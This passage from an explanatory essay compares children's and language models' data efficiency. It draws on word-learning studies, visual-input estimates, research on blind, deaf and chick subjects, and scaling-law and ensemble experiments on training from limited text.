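No child has heard the mixture of text used in the contest. Feng and colleagues' "Baby Scale" study came closer to real experience by training models on transcripts from twenty families' home cameras. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens. With more text, the models' grammar improved much more than their knowledge of meaning. When models were trained on all the families' speech combined, their judgements of word similarity had a correlation of only about 0.15 with people's.

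Feng and colleagues also trained GPT-BERT, the design that won the 2024 contest, on the same transcripts. When all the transcripts were combined, it did no better on grammar than GPT-2 trained on the same text with the same vocabulary. Its large lead in the contest may depend on having more data than this small amount of speech, or may be partly due to the weak baseline.

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, the researchers measured 175 features of the transcripts. Models tended to do better when neighbouring words predicted each other well and when the speech had a wide variety of grammatical patterns. These links are tentative, because the researchers tested so many features on only 25 sets of training text, some of which overlapped. Chance also affected the scores, which could vary by two or three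 points when the same model was trained five times on the same speech.

On most tests, the models improved more per word of training on dialogues that GPT-4 wrote in the style of family talk than on real transcripts. The content of the text therefore matters as well as the amount, perhaps because the invented dialogues cover more subjects than family conversations do. This makes the gap between models and children harder to explain, because children learn well from speech that is poor training material for a transformer.

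The probabilities the models gave to words also predicted when children begin to say them no better than a simple count of how often each word occurs.

### Children speed up and language models do not

Patel inferred from the size of the data gap that people are on a different scaling curve. Frank (2026) measured the shape of that curve for early vocabulary in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. He used five datasets, three from the United States and one each from Norway and Japan, covering 1,841 children aged eight months to three years. Parents had used a standard checklist to mark which words their child said, at least three times as the child grew.

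Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it. The probability that child *i* says word *j* is

*P* = exp(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*) / (1 + exp(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

where *δⱼ* is the difficulty of the word and *θᵢ* is the child's ability, which grows with age:

*θᵢ*(*t*) = *ξᵢ* + *κᵢ* log(*t* / 18) + log(*H*)

Here *t* is age in months, *H* is the number of waking hours in a month, and *ξᵢ* reflects that some children learn more efficiently than others at every age. The exponent *κᵢ* describes how learning changes with age. In effect, the evidence a child has gathered about words grows in proportion to *t* raised to the power *κᵢ*. Adults talk to children at about the same rate throughout this age range, so age is a fair stand-in for the number of words heard. If *κᵢ* is 1, each hour of speech adds the same amount of evidence, and if it is higher, later hours add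 more.

The average exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3 in every set of records. Suppose *κ* is 12 and a child has a 10 percent chance of saying a word at 18 months. By 24 months, the odds have grown by a factor of (24/18)¹² ≈ 32, and the chance is 78 percent. With an exponent of 1, the odds would grow by only a third, the chance would be 13 percent, and the child would not reach 78 percent until age 47. With an exponent of 12, an hour of speech at 24 months adds about 24 times as much evidence as an hour at 18 months.

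When Frank forced the exponent to be 1, the model fitted far worse. It predicted that children would learn the checklist words between the ages of five months and 21 years, although the records run from eight months to three years. He also used transcripts to estimate how often a child has heard each word before saying it, and found that this number falls steeply with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

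For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of recorded family speech, about what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how improbable each of 609 checklist words was under the model during training and estimated an exponent from the curve, typically 1.16. To rule out an effect of repeating the same text, he then trained 180 models from scratch on collections of different sizes, and again found no acceleration. The same estimation method still gave exponents between about 6 and 10 for the children, and a correction for averaging over many children brought them back above 10.

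The models followed an ordinary scaling law, in which each doubling of the text removed about 20 percent of the loss that more text could still remove. At that rate, cutting the remaining loss to a tenth takes about 1,300 times as much text. A learner that gets better at learning may not need such an increase, so Frank proposes this acceleration as a possible explanation of the data gap.

Acceleration in this form cannot be the whole explanation. With an exponent of 12, an hour of speech at age four would be worth nearly 50,000 times as much as one at 18 months, which is hard to believe. The acceleration presumably slows after the toddler years, but the records stop at age three.

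The size of the exponent is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Parents report what a child says, so an improvement in pronunciation can look like an improvement in learning. The children's data are also yes-or-no answers, while the probability a model assigns to a word changes gradually. If children start to say a word only when their knowledge of it passes a threshold, the answers will switch quickly from no to yes even if the knowledge builds up steadily. Using the same formula for both does not remove this difference. The decline in how many times a child needs to hear a word is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on how steep the curves are.

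### What could cause the acceleration

Frank's new models all belong to one family, GPT-2, but he also reanalysed published results for BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of the older LSTM, all trained on ordinary text. Their exponents were all close to 1 too. Transformers and LSTMs are wired very differently, so the choice between them evidently makes little difference to acceleration. All of these models learn by gradient descent to predict words, and none changes how it learns during training. These results suggest that architecture in the narrow sense does not explain the exponents, though an untried design could still behave differently.

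Children's learning may speed up because their brains mature. Memory and the speed of recognizing words improve greatly in the first three years, so an older child gets more out of each sentence. The cause would then be an inherited timetable, which engineers could imitate by enlarging a network during training or changing its learning rule on a schedule.

Children may also learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the object next to the cup, and one who knows some grammar can tell whether a new word names a thing or an action. However, an earlier analysis that Frank discusses found that word learning cannot accelerate just because known words make other words easier to learn. Learning to learn would also have to include getting better at drawing conclusions from what people say.

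Changes in what children hear are a less likely cause. Parents do not adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and language models have not benefited from training on text ordered by difficulty. But Frank leaves open the possibility that conversations become richer as a child begins to answer. His study compares how well different models fit the records and does not change the children's experience, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

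Premature babies offer one way to separate the effects of maturation and experience. A child born two months early has heard two more months of speech than a full-term child whose brain is the same age. Suppose the full-term child is 18 months old and the premature one is 20 months old. If the acceleration comes entirely from experience, with an exponent of 12, the premature child's odds of saying a given word should be about 3.5 times as high. If it comes from maturation, they should be only slightly higher. Premature birth can itself slow development, so researchers would have to choose healthy children and allow for any remaining delay.

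Deaf children who first meet a sign language at four or five provide the opposite comparison, since they have older brains but little experience of language. They should pick up signs quickly from the start if maturation is the cause, but begin slowly and then speed up if children have to learn how to learn from language. This comparison is also complicated, because going without language for years may do lasting harm.

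With artificial networks, researchers can change one thing at a time. They could keep Frank's text and his 609 words, and train one set of models with new wiring, a second that grows on a timetable, and a third that starts from weights produced by meta-learning, as in McCoy and Griffiths's experiment. An exponent well above 1 in any set would show that its change can cause acceleration, though not that it does so in children. If only the new wiring caused acceleration, that would directly support the idea that the brain's advantage lies in its architecture. If meta-learning caused it in an ordinary transformer, engineers could get accelerating returns from the architecture they already have.

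## What sensory and bodily experience adds

Word counts leave out most of what a child takes in. Before a toddler says "cup", she has seen, held and dropped cups hundreds of times. Some critics of the argument from the brain reply that sight, sound and touch supply the missing training data. If they are right, a child and a language model learn from similar amounts of data, and premise 2 is false.

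### How much the eyes deliver

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* contains the best-known version of the calculation. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries 10 bytes a second:

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

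That is 1,150 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). He compares it with a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 20 terabytes at two bytes per token. The child has therefore taken in almost 60 times as much data.

LeCun's figure of ten bytes (80 bits) a second is too high for one fibre, though. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural movement to guinea pig retinas and recorded the output of individual cells. The average for each type of cell was between 6 and 13 bits a second, roughly a tenth of LeCun's figure. The guinea pig's 100,000 or so fibres together sent 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send nearly 10 million. The critic whom Byrnes answered adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. That makes 1.5 megabytes a second,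 or 86 terabytes by age four.

Text corpora have also grown. The 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout take up 80 terabytes, roughly as much as the child's visual input, so the child no longer has a large lead. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens, within Patel's range for the leading models of 2026, would be more than twice the child's visual input. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun has lowered his estimate and now puts both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes.

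Even the corrected total depends on where along the visual pathway the bits are counted. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye produce 1.6 billion bits a second. *The restless brain* gives a million bits a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The table applies each rate to LeCun's 16,000 hours.

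| Where one counts | Bits a second | Terabytes by age four | Compared with 80 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 11,500 | 140 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun's first estimate) | 160 million | 1,150 | 14 times as much |
| Optic nerves (from Koch and colleagues) | 12 million | 86 | about the same |
| Optic nerves (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7 | a eleventh |
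| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 0.07 | less than a thousandth |

None of these rows measures how much a child could learn from the input. A baby in a high chair looks at the same kitchen for half an hour, and each glance is almost predictable from the one before. Neighbouring cells also partly repeat one another, although Koch and colleagues treated them as independent. Other bits are unpredictable but useless, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Text is redundant too, since a token that takes up 16 bits in storage carries only about 4 bits of information. But people write down what they think is worth telling, including facts such as the periodic table that a child could not learn by watching a kitchen.

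Counting in tokens gives yet another answer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses by adulthood. A hundred billion is about 260 tokens per waking second, roughly what many models use for a single picture. Llama 4 Scout was still trained on 400 times as many. Whether the senses close the gap therefore depends on the unit. Studying people who grow up without part of this input is more informative.

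### Growing up without sight or hearing

Byrnes believes that more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a blind four-year-old has received less than one terabyte of data by the corrected count, around a hundredth of the text corpus. Like Patel, Byrnes takes the intelligence of blind people as evidence against the sensory explanation. Neither cites developmental studies, but these largely support what they say about blindness.

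In 2024 Erin Campbell and colleagues used parents' reports to compare the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth with those of 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though this varied a lot, and they used much the same kinds of words. With the average delay, a blind two-year-old would know about as many words as a sighted child of eighteen months. If that delay came entirely from needing to hear more speech, sight would make learning early vocabulary about 1.3 times as data-efficient, which is tiny compared with a gap of many thousands.

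Blind children also learn words for seeing. In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe Kelli, a girl blind from birth. When they asked her to "look up" at about age three, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads. She tapped a table when told she could touch it but not look at it, and explored it with her hands when told she could look. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2019 that blind and sighted adults largely agree about how verbs such as "peek" and "stare" differ in meaning. People can evidently learn such distinctions from the way others talk.

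Deaf children's development depends heavily on access to language. Those whose parents sign to them from birth reach the usual milestones at about the usual ages. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children go years without a language they can fully perceive. Naomi Caselli, Jennie Pyers and Amy Lieberman found in 2021 that deaf children of hearing parents built vocabulary in American Sign Language at a normal rate if they were exposed to it by six months of age.

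Long delays in learning a first language do lasting harm. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues reported in 2002 that adults who were born deaf and had little language in early childhood did poorly in languages they learned later. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well in English as hearing people who learned it as a second language. So the harm comes from missing early language, not sound, and it extends beyond grammar. Brenda Schick and colleagues tested whether 176 deaf children, aged about four to eight, understood that someone else can hold a false belief. Those from deaf families did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents were significantly behind.

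Patel adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet still develop general intelligence. He gives no count to support this. Fluent signers convey ideas at about the same rate as speakers, so a child in a signing home may get as much language as a hearing child.

The evidence from deafblind people is weaker than Patel and Byrnes suggest. Helen Keller was six when a teacher began spelling words into her hand. She learned hundreds of them within months and later graduated from college, but she had been able to see and hear until she was 19 months old. In 1986 Carol Chomsky tested three deafblind adults who understood speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Their English was excellent, but none of them had been deafblind from birth. Many people who are deafblind from birth never acquire a full language. They often have other disabilities, and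 few grow up with someone who can communicate fluently by touch, so their difficulties do not show that sight or hearing is necessary for learning language either.

These studies make it very unlikely that children need so little text because they see so much. But a blind child still handles objects, moves through rooms and talks with people who respond, so is not a text-only learner. Even one percent of a sighted child's sensory input would be 120,000 bits a second, while the words adults speak around a child carry only about one or two. A modest amount of touch, action and social contact could be enough to give words their meaning, and no experiment on people can remove all three.

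### Video from a child's head

Researchers can also test how much a child's visual experience helps a network. Pictures helped little in the BabyLM contest, but those pictures did not come from a child's life. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They came from 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Training made the network's internal description of a frame resemble its description of the words spoken at that moment.

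The network then had to pick which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 62 percent of the time on frames from the child's own surroundings, where guessing would give 25 percent. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored only about five points higher. So a fairly ordinary network can learn some first words from about one percent of a toddler's waking hours. But its score fell to 35 percent on unfamiliar pictures of single objects. The network also learned from written transcripts, so someone had already divided the speech into words, and the test covered only things a camera can see.

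In 2021 Emin Orhan extrapolated from networks trained on head-camera and similar video, and estimated that a network would need between a million and a billion years of experience to recognize objects as well as an adult. In 2023 he repeated the exercise with a different training method, and increased the size of the network and the images along with the amount of video. He estimated that a vision transformer (a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of patches) with 2.5 billion parameters would need 20,000 hours of video, which is less visual experience than a child has by age five. The largest network he trained had 633 million parameters and used 5,000 hours of video, so the second figure is also an extrapolation. It still suggests that much of the apparent gap in vision came from small networks, low-resolution images and the choice of training method.

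Neural networks still have trouble learning from ordinary video of children's lives. Bria Long and colleagues released 493 hours of it in 2024 as the BabyView dataset, and networks trained on it did worse than networks trained on curated datasets, especially in vision. This may be partly because of how the networks use the footage. Infants see a few individual things, such as their own cup, over and over, and *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) proposes that this repetition lets them generalize from so few examples.

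### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. In an experiment by Justin Wood of Indiana University, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber with two screens. The only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and stay near it, so in the second week Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other. Most chicks recognized the familiar object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even when the new object looked more like what they had seen in the first week.

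Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine for *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* A simulated chick moved around the chamber and recorded 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised real chicks. At ten images a second, this is a little over two hours of looking per condition. Vision transformers with random starting weights then learned to give similar internal descriptions to images recorded within 0.3 seconds of each other. The researchers froze these networks and trained a simple classifier on their output to tell the two objects apart.

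All but the smallest transformer matched or beat the chicks on views that were new to the classifier. Convolutional networks scored 7.3 percent higher than the transformers, so having no built-in assumptions about space lowered the transformers' scores only slightly. The chicks and the networks did not have exactly equal amounts of experience. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, which would make 3 million in a week. The networks went through their 80,000 images 100 times, or 8 million in all.

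But the test was easier for the networks. Their classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoints, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier saw only one range. However, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, found that even untrained convolutional networks scored between 60 and 76 percent, where guessing gives 50. The best trained one reached 89 percent. A network whose blocks each learned from their own error, without backpropagation through the whole network, also performed as well as the chicks. Because so many designs pass this test, it gives little information about which one the brain uses.

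Networks did much worse when they had to act on what they saw. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, placed 312 simulated animals in the virtual chambers and rewarded them only for finding novelty. Every real chick became attached to its object, but only 37 percent of the simulated animals did. When the viewpoint changed, 87 percent of the chicks recognized the object, compared with 5 percent of the simulated animals. Another 21 percent of the simulated animals preferred the wrong object because its image was more like the one they remembered.

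*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test. For five days, each chick saw one object turning in front of one background. All of the chicks later recognized the object against new backgrounds, but none of the simulated animals did, even though the researchers now rewarded them directly for keeping the object in view. Larger networks, memory, motion-sensitive "eyes" and ten times more training did not help, and neither did adding vision networks that others had trained on huge collections of pictures. Parts of those networks separated the object from the background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the simulated animals could not learn which features to use.

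A lack of sensory data probably doesn't explain this failure. If an object and its background always appear together, a learner needs some reason to treat them as separate. The chicks apparently hatch with a bias that provides one, such as a tendency to group whatever moves together. The simulated animals all used the same reinforcement learning method from 2017, so newer methods might do better.

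Another experiment suggests that experience cannot easily remove such assumptions. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) describes four chicks raised in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events, all four still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared. The group was small, but the researchers tested each chick many times. They suggest that the expectation forms before hatching, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina like moving objects. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) reports that training on simulated waves of this kind is enough to make a transformer sensitive to edges and shapes.

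### Choosing what to experience

A child also decides where to look, what to pick up and what to ask, and a well-chosen example can be worth many random ones. Suppose a learner has to find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It needs about a thousand tests at random temperatures to come within a degree or so, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. Each test gives one bit, a yes or a no, in both cases, but testing the middle ensures that the answer is informative.

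In the best-known experiment on the value of action, in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw nearly the same things. The walkers learned to put out their paws when approaching a surface and to avoid a steep drop. The passengers did not, although they learned to do both within days once they could move about freely. The kittens therefore learned more from nearly the same visual input when their own movements produced it, at least about guiding movement by sight.

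Studies of children suggest the same about other kinds of learning. Katarina Begus and colleagues found in 2014 that 16-month-olds were better at copying what an adult did with an object if they had pointed at that object first. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) gives evidence that the way toddlers direct their eyes produces better training data for a neural network. Older children can also ask questions, and Michelle Chouinard's 2007 analysis of recorded conversations found that preschoolers asked adults for information about 76 times an hour.

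None of these studies gives a data-efficiency multiplier for a whole childhood. The gain from choosing is probably smaller for language than for the melting point, because babies cannot choose the sentences they hear and learn a lot before they can ask questions. Choosing also helps little if the learner chooses badly. The simulated animals of Pak and colleagues could move freely, and they did far worse than networks that learned from a recorded tour.

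A learner can choose its own training data without a new architecture. A commenter in Byrnes's exchange with the critic points out that people get feedback on their own mistakes and can look for information they lack, whereas a model in pretraining gets text that others wrote, regardless of what it already knows. Reinforcement learning has begun to change this by letting a model learn from its own attempts. A machine version of the kitten carousel could measure the benefit. One network would choose its own lessons, an identical network would receive those same lessons, and a third would get random ones. How many times more data the third network needed would show how much good choices help, and comparing the first two would show whether it matters that a network makes the choices itself.

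## What larger models and longer training gain from fixed data

AI developers have had little reason to make models learn from less text. Text from the web was cheap and computation was expensive, so a developer with money to spend usually did better to add new text than to try to get more out of the old. That is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. So researchers have begun to ask how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text. Most of their experiments keep the transformer and change its size and training recipe, so they measure how much of the data gap engineers can close without a new architecture.

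*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text throughout, with the same amount of computation. Developers could therefore have used a quarter of the text with almost no loss in performance. Passes beyond the fourth help less and less.

### The most that size alone can save

Larger models also get more out of each token. Patel's argument that this cannot explain the gap rests on the Chinchilla scaling law, which its authors fitted in 2022 to more than 400 transformers:

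*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss on new text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants the researchers chose to fit their results. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

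Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For a given number of operations, the loss is lowest when

α × *A* / *N*^α = β × *B* / *D*^β

At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. Its data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started, which means that the data can shrink by a factor of

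(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, this comes to 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the original results from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" therefore slightly overstates how much size explains.

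In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain and about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. If one synapse equals one parameter, the brain is twenty times larger than the model, and the corrected law gives a roughly fourfold saving in data. A synapse may well be worth more than one parameter, but that would matter little, because under this law no increase in size can cut the data needed by more than a factor of seven. An infinitely large model that read a person's 267 million tokens once would only match a model of the best size trained on 1.9 billion.

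This limit applies to models with the best mix of size and data, which is around 20 tokens per parameter. Many models are far from that mix, because small models are cheaper to run and developers often train them on much more text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. By the corrected law, an infinitely large model could match it with 1/166 of the text. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the fraction is 1/33. A good part of the data gap between people and small models therefore comes from developers' choice to keep the models small. Even so, the infinitely large model would need 90 billion tokens to match the smaller Llama, about 340 times what a person encounters. Patel estimates that the leading models have between a few and a few dozen tokens per parameter, so the lower limit is about right for them.

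### Small networks in cars

The same law shows why a small network can need so much data. With the corrected constants, a model half the best size needs 2.5 times as much data to reach the same loss, and a model a quarter of the best size needs 18 times as much. A model an eighth of the best size cannot reach that loss with any amount of data, because its size term alone is too large.

The critic whom Byrnes answered thinks this is a major reason self-driving cars need so many miles. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. The simulators that Tesla and Waymo use for training can be much larger, because they run in data centres.

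These multipliers come from language models, so they may not hold for driving. The argument also has a gap, because a company can train a large network first and then train a small one to reproduce its outputs, a method called distillation. The small network still limits how well the car can drive, but the company can use its real driving data as efficiently as the large network allows. If size were the main obstacle, a large network in a data centre should already be able to learn to drive in a simulator from far fewer miles, but nobody has shown this.

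### What the scaling law leaves out

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the law's recommended split of computation between model size and data. But that split is meant for training where text is plentiful and the model reads it only once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the formula treats a second reading of a text as new text and cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

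A person is far outside the range where the law works. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the law fit poorly for the five models with the least text for their size, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. These models had losses up to 70 percent higher than models trained with similar computation. A person with Patel's 267 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses has about three tokens per million synapses.

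How much a model overfits depends heavily on how it is trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) extends the scaling law with a penalty for repeated passes over the same text. The penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. Strong weight decay, a safeguard against overfitting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, reduced the penalty by about 70 percent. Patel's limit might therefore be quite different for a model trained with such safeguards.

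### Stronger safeguards and several models at once

Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 million tokens of web text, somewhat less than Patel's figure for a person. Their baseline was an ordinary transformer with the usual weight decay of 0.1. They trained it at different sizes, giving each size the number of passes over the data that worked best for it. The lowest loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

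They then tuned the weight decay too and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger models kept doing better, up to 140 times the size the Chinchilla law recommends for so little text. As model size grows without limit, the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more. The models start from different random weights and read the text in different orders, so each learns somewhat different patterns and their errors partly cancel. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than 3.43, the best that a single model of any size could reach. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

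The baseline would need 2.29 times as much text to match the single model's limit and 5.17 times as much to match the ensemble's. Both figures are extrapolations. For the best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the figure was 3.75. Training it took about 16 passes over the text per model and some 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly ten thousand times as many as training a model of the size Chinchilla recommends for one pass over the same text.

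Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with more text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated limit for ensembles was still more than five times as data-efficient as the baseline. The finished model doesn't have to be large either. They distilled eight models into one with 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

These results give some support to Gwern's idea of the brain as an oversized network, because the best models had seven parameters for every token of text. But making a single model larger and regularizing it properly cut the data needed by only a factor of about two.

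Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found another reason to doubt that size explains much. The Chinchilla law has separate, additive terms for size and data, so extra text should lower the loss by the same amount in small and large models. In their well-regularized models, extra text helped the large ones more, so size helped less when text was scarce, as it is for a child.

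Xu and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn by restoring hidden words, do much better than ordinary ones on repeated text. Xu and colleagues found the same with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model, and this difference means little because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound. Hiding some of the input words during ordinary training still helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it required a second calculation in every training step.

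### The Slowrun

The research company Q Labs runs an open contest, the Slowrun, to reach the lowest loss using 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by March 2026 an ensemble of models totaling 18 billion parameters did as well as a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get many different models with less computation than training each from scratch, which makes every model learn the basics again. The method takes many snapshots of a few models with 1.8 billion parameters. The learning rate starts high and falls over two passes through the text. The program then saves a snapshot and raises the rate again, which pushes the model away from its current solution and towards a different one.

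After the first eight of these cycles, each new snapshot learns from the previous one as well as from the text. The text gives only the word that came next, whereas the previous snapshot gives a probability for every word, which shows what other words were plausible. Finally, the program uses a small amount of text kept out of training to decide how much weight to give each snapshot's predictions. It often gives more weight to snapshots that are mediocre alone but do well where the others fail.

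The contest measures data efficiency against standard models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table applies the same measure to the results that Mandal and colleagues report, including their ordinary training runs.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Passes, all models together | Loss | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
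| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The first row shows that the contest's standard models are a weak baseline. A single pass with the larger, better-tuned model, without repetition or ensembling, does as well as the standard models would with 2.3 times the data. Relative to that single pass, the full method improves data efficiency by a factor of 5.6, close to the 5.17 that Kim and colleagues estimated.

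Some of the gain also comes from a change of architecture, in which the model runs ten of its thirty layers five times in a row. Mandal and colleagues do not report how much this contributes. When they removed learning from the previous snapshot, the loss after 256 passes was 3.028, which lowers the multiplier from 12 to about 10.8.

On three tests of science questions and everyday physical knowledge, the larger run averaged 66 percent, which a standard model would need 16 times as much text to reach. However, standard models' scores rise slowly and unevenly in this range, so a one-point difference can change the multiplier a lot. Mandal and colleagues tested q0 only with 100 million tokens. An ensemble also takes more compute to use, since every snapshot has to process each prompt. Mandal and colleagues expect that distillation could remove this extra compute, as it did for Kim and colleagues,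 but have not tried it.

### Writing new text from old

Another way to use computation in place of data is to have a model write more text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to do this without help from a stronger model trained on more text. They first searched the training text for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They then trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, they gave this model documents from the training text, and it wrote new ones to add to that text.

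The new documents are more than paraphrases. From a forum post comparing coffeehouses in San Diego, the model produced an essay about espresso machines and a magazine-style piece on the city's coffee scene. Yang and colleagues think the model has to work out what two documents have in common, which ordinary training never requires. But in the smaller of their two experiments, 15 percent of the new documents contained factual errors, compared with 2 percent of the real ones.

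Both experiments used models with 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, the researchers had 10 billion tokens of real text and trained each model on 200 billion tokens in total. The baseline model went through the real text 20 times. The model trained with their method went through 75 billion tokens of new documents once and the real text 12.5 times. A third model had 200 billion tokens of real text. The baseline answered 47.7 percent of test questions correctly. The new method raised this by 2.3 percentage points and the larger supply of real text raised it by 5.5, so the method achieved 42 percent of the gain from having 20 times as much real text.

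In the larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion in total, the share was 48 percent. But the researchers had only 482 billion real tokens for the comparison model, so this is about half the gain from ten times as much real text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, as they often roughly do, the method had the same effect as 3.5 times as much real text in the smaller experiment and three times as much in the larger. The perplexity results are less encouraging. On one collection of web pages, the method achieved about half of the possible improvement in the smaller experiment and only a sixth in the larger.

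Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final training run. They didn't count the computation needed to find the pairs, train the writing model and generate up to 125 billion tokens, so their method takes more computation than the comparison shows.

### Teaching a trained model a new subject

Patel's hardest question was why models need so many examples of each new skill even after pretraining. Part of the answer may be that developers fine-tune them badly. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on up to 4 billion tokens of general web text and only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The usual method is to finish pretraining, reset the training program and train on the new subject alone. Mixing general text back in during that last stage improved the models on the new subject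 as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times as many examples of it would have.

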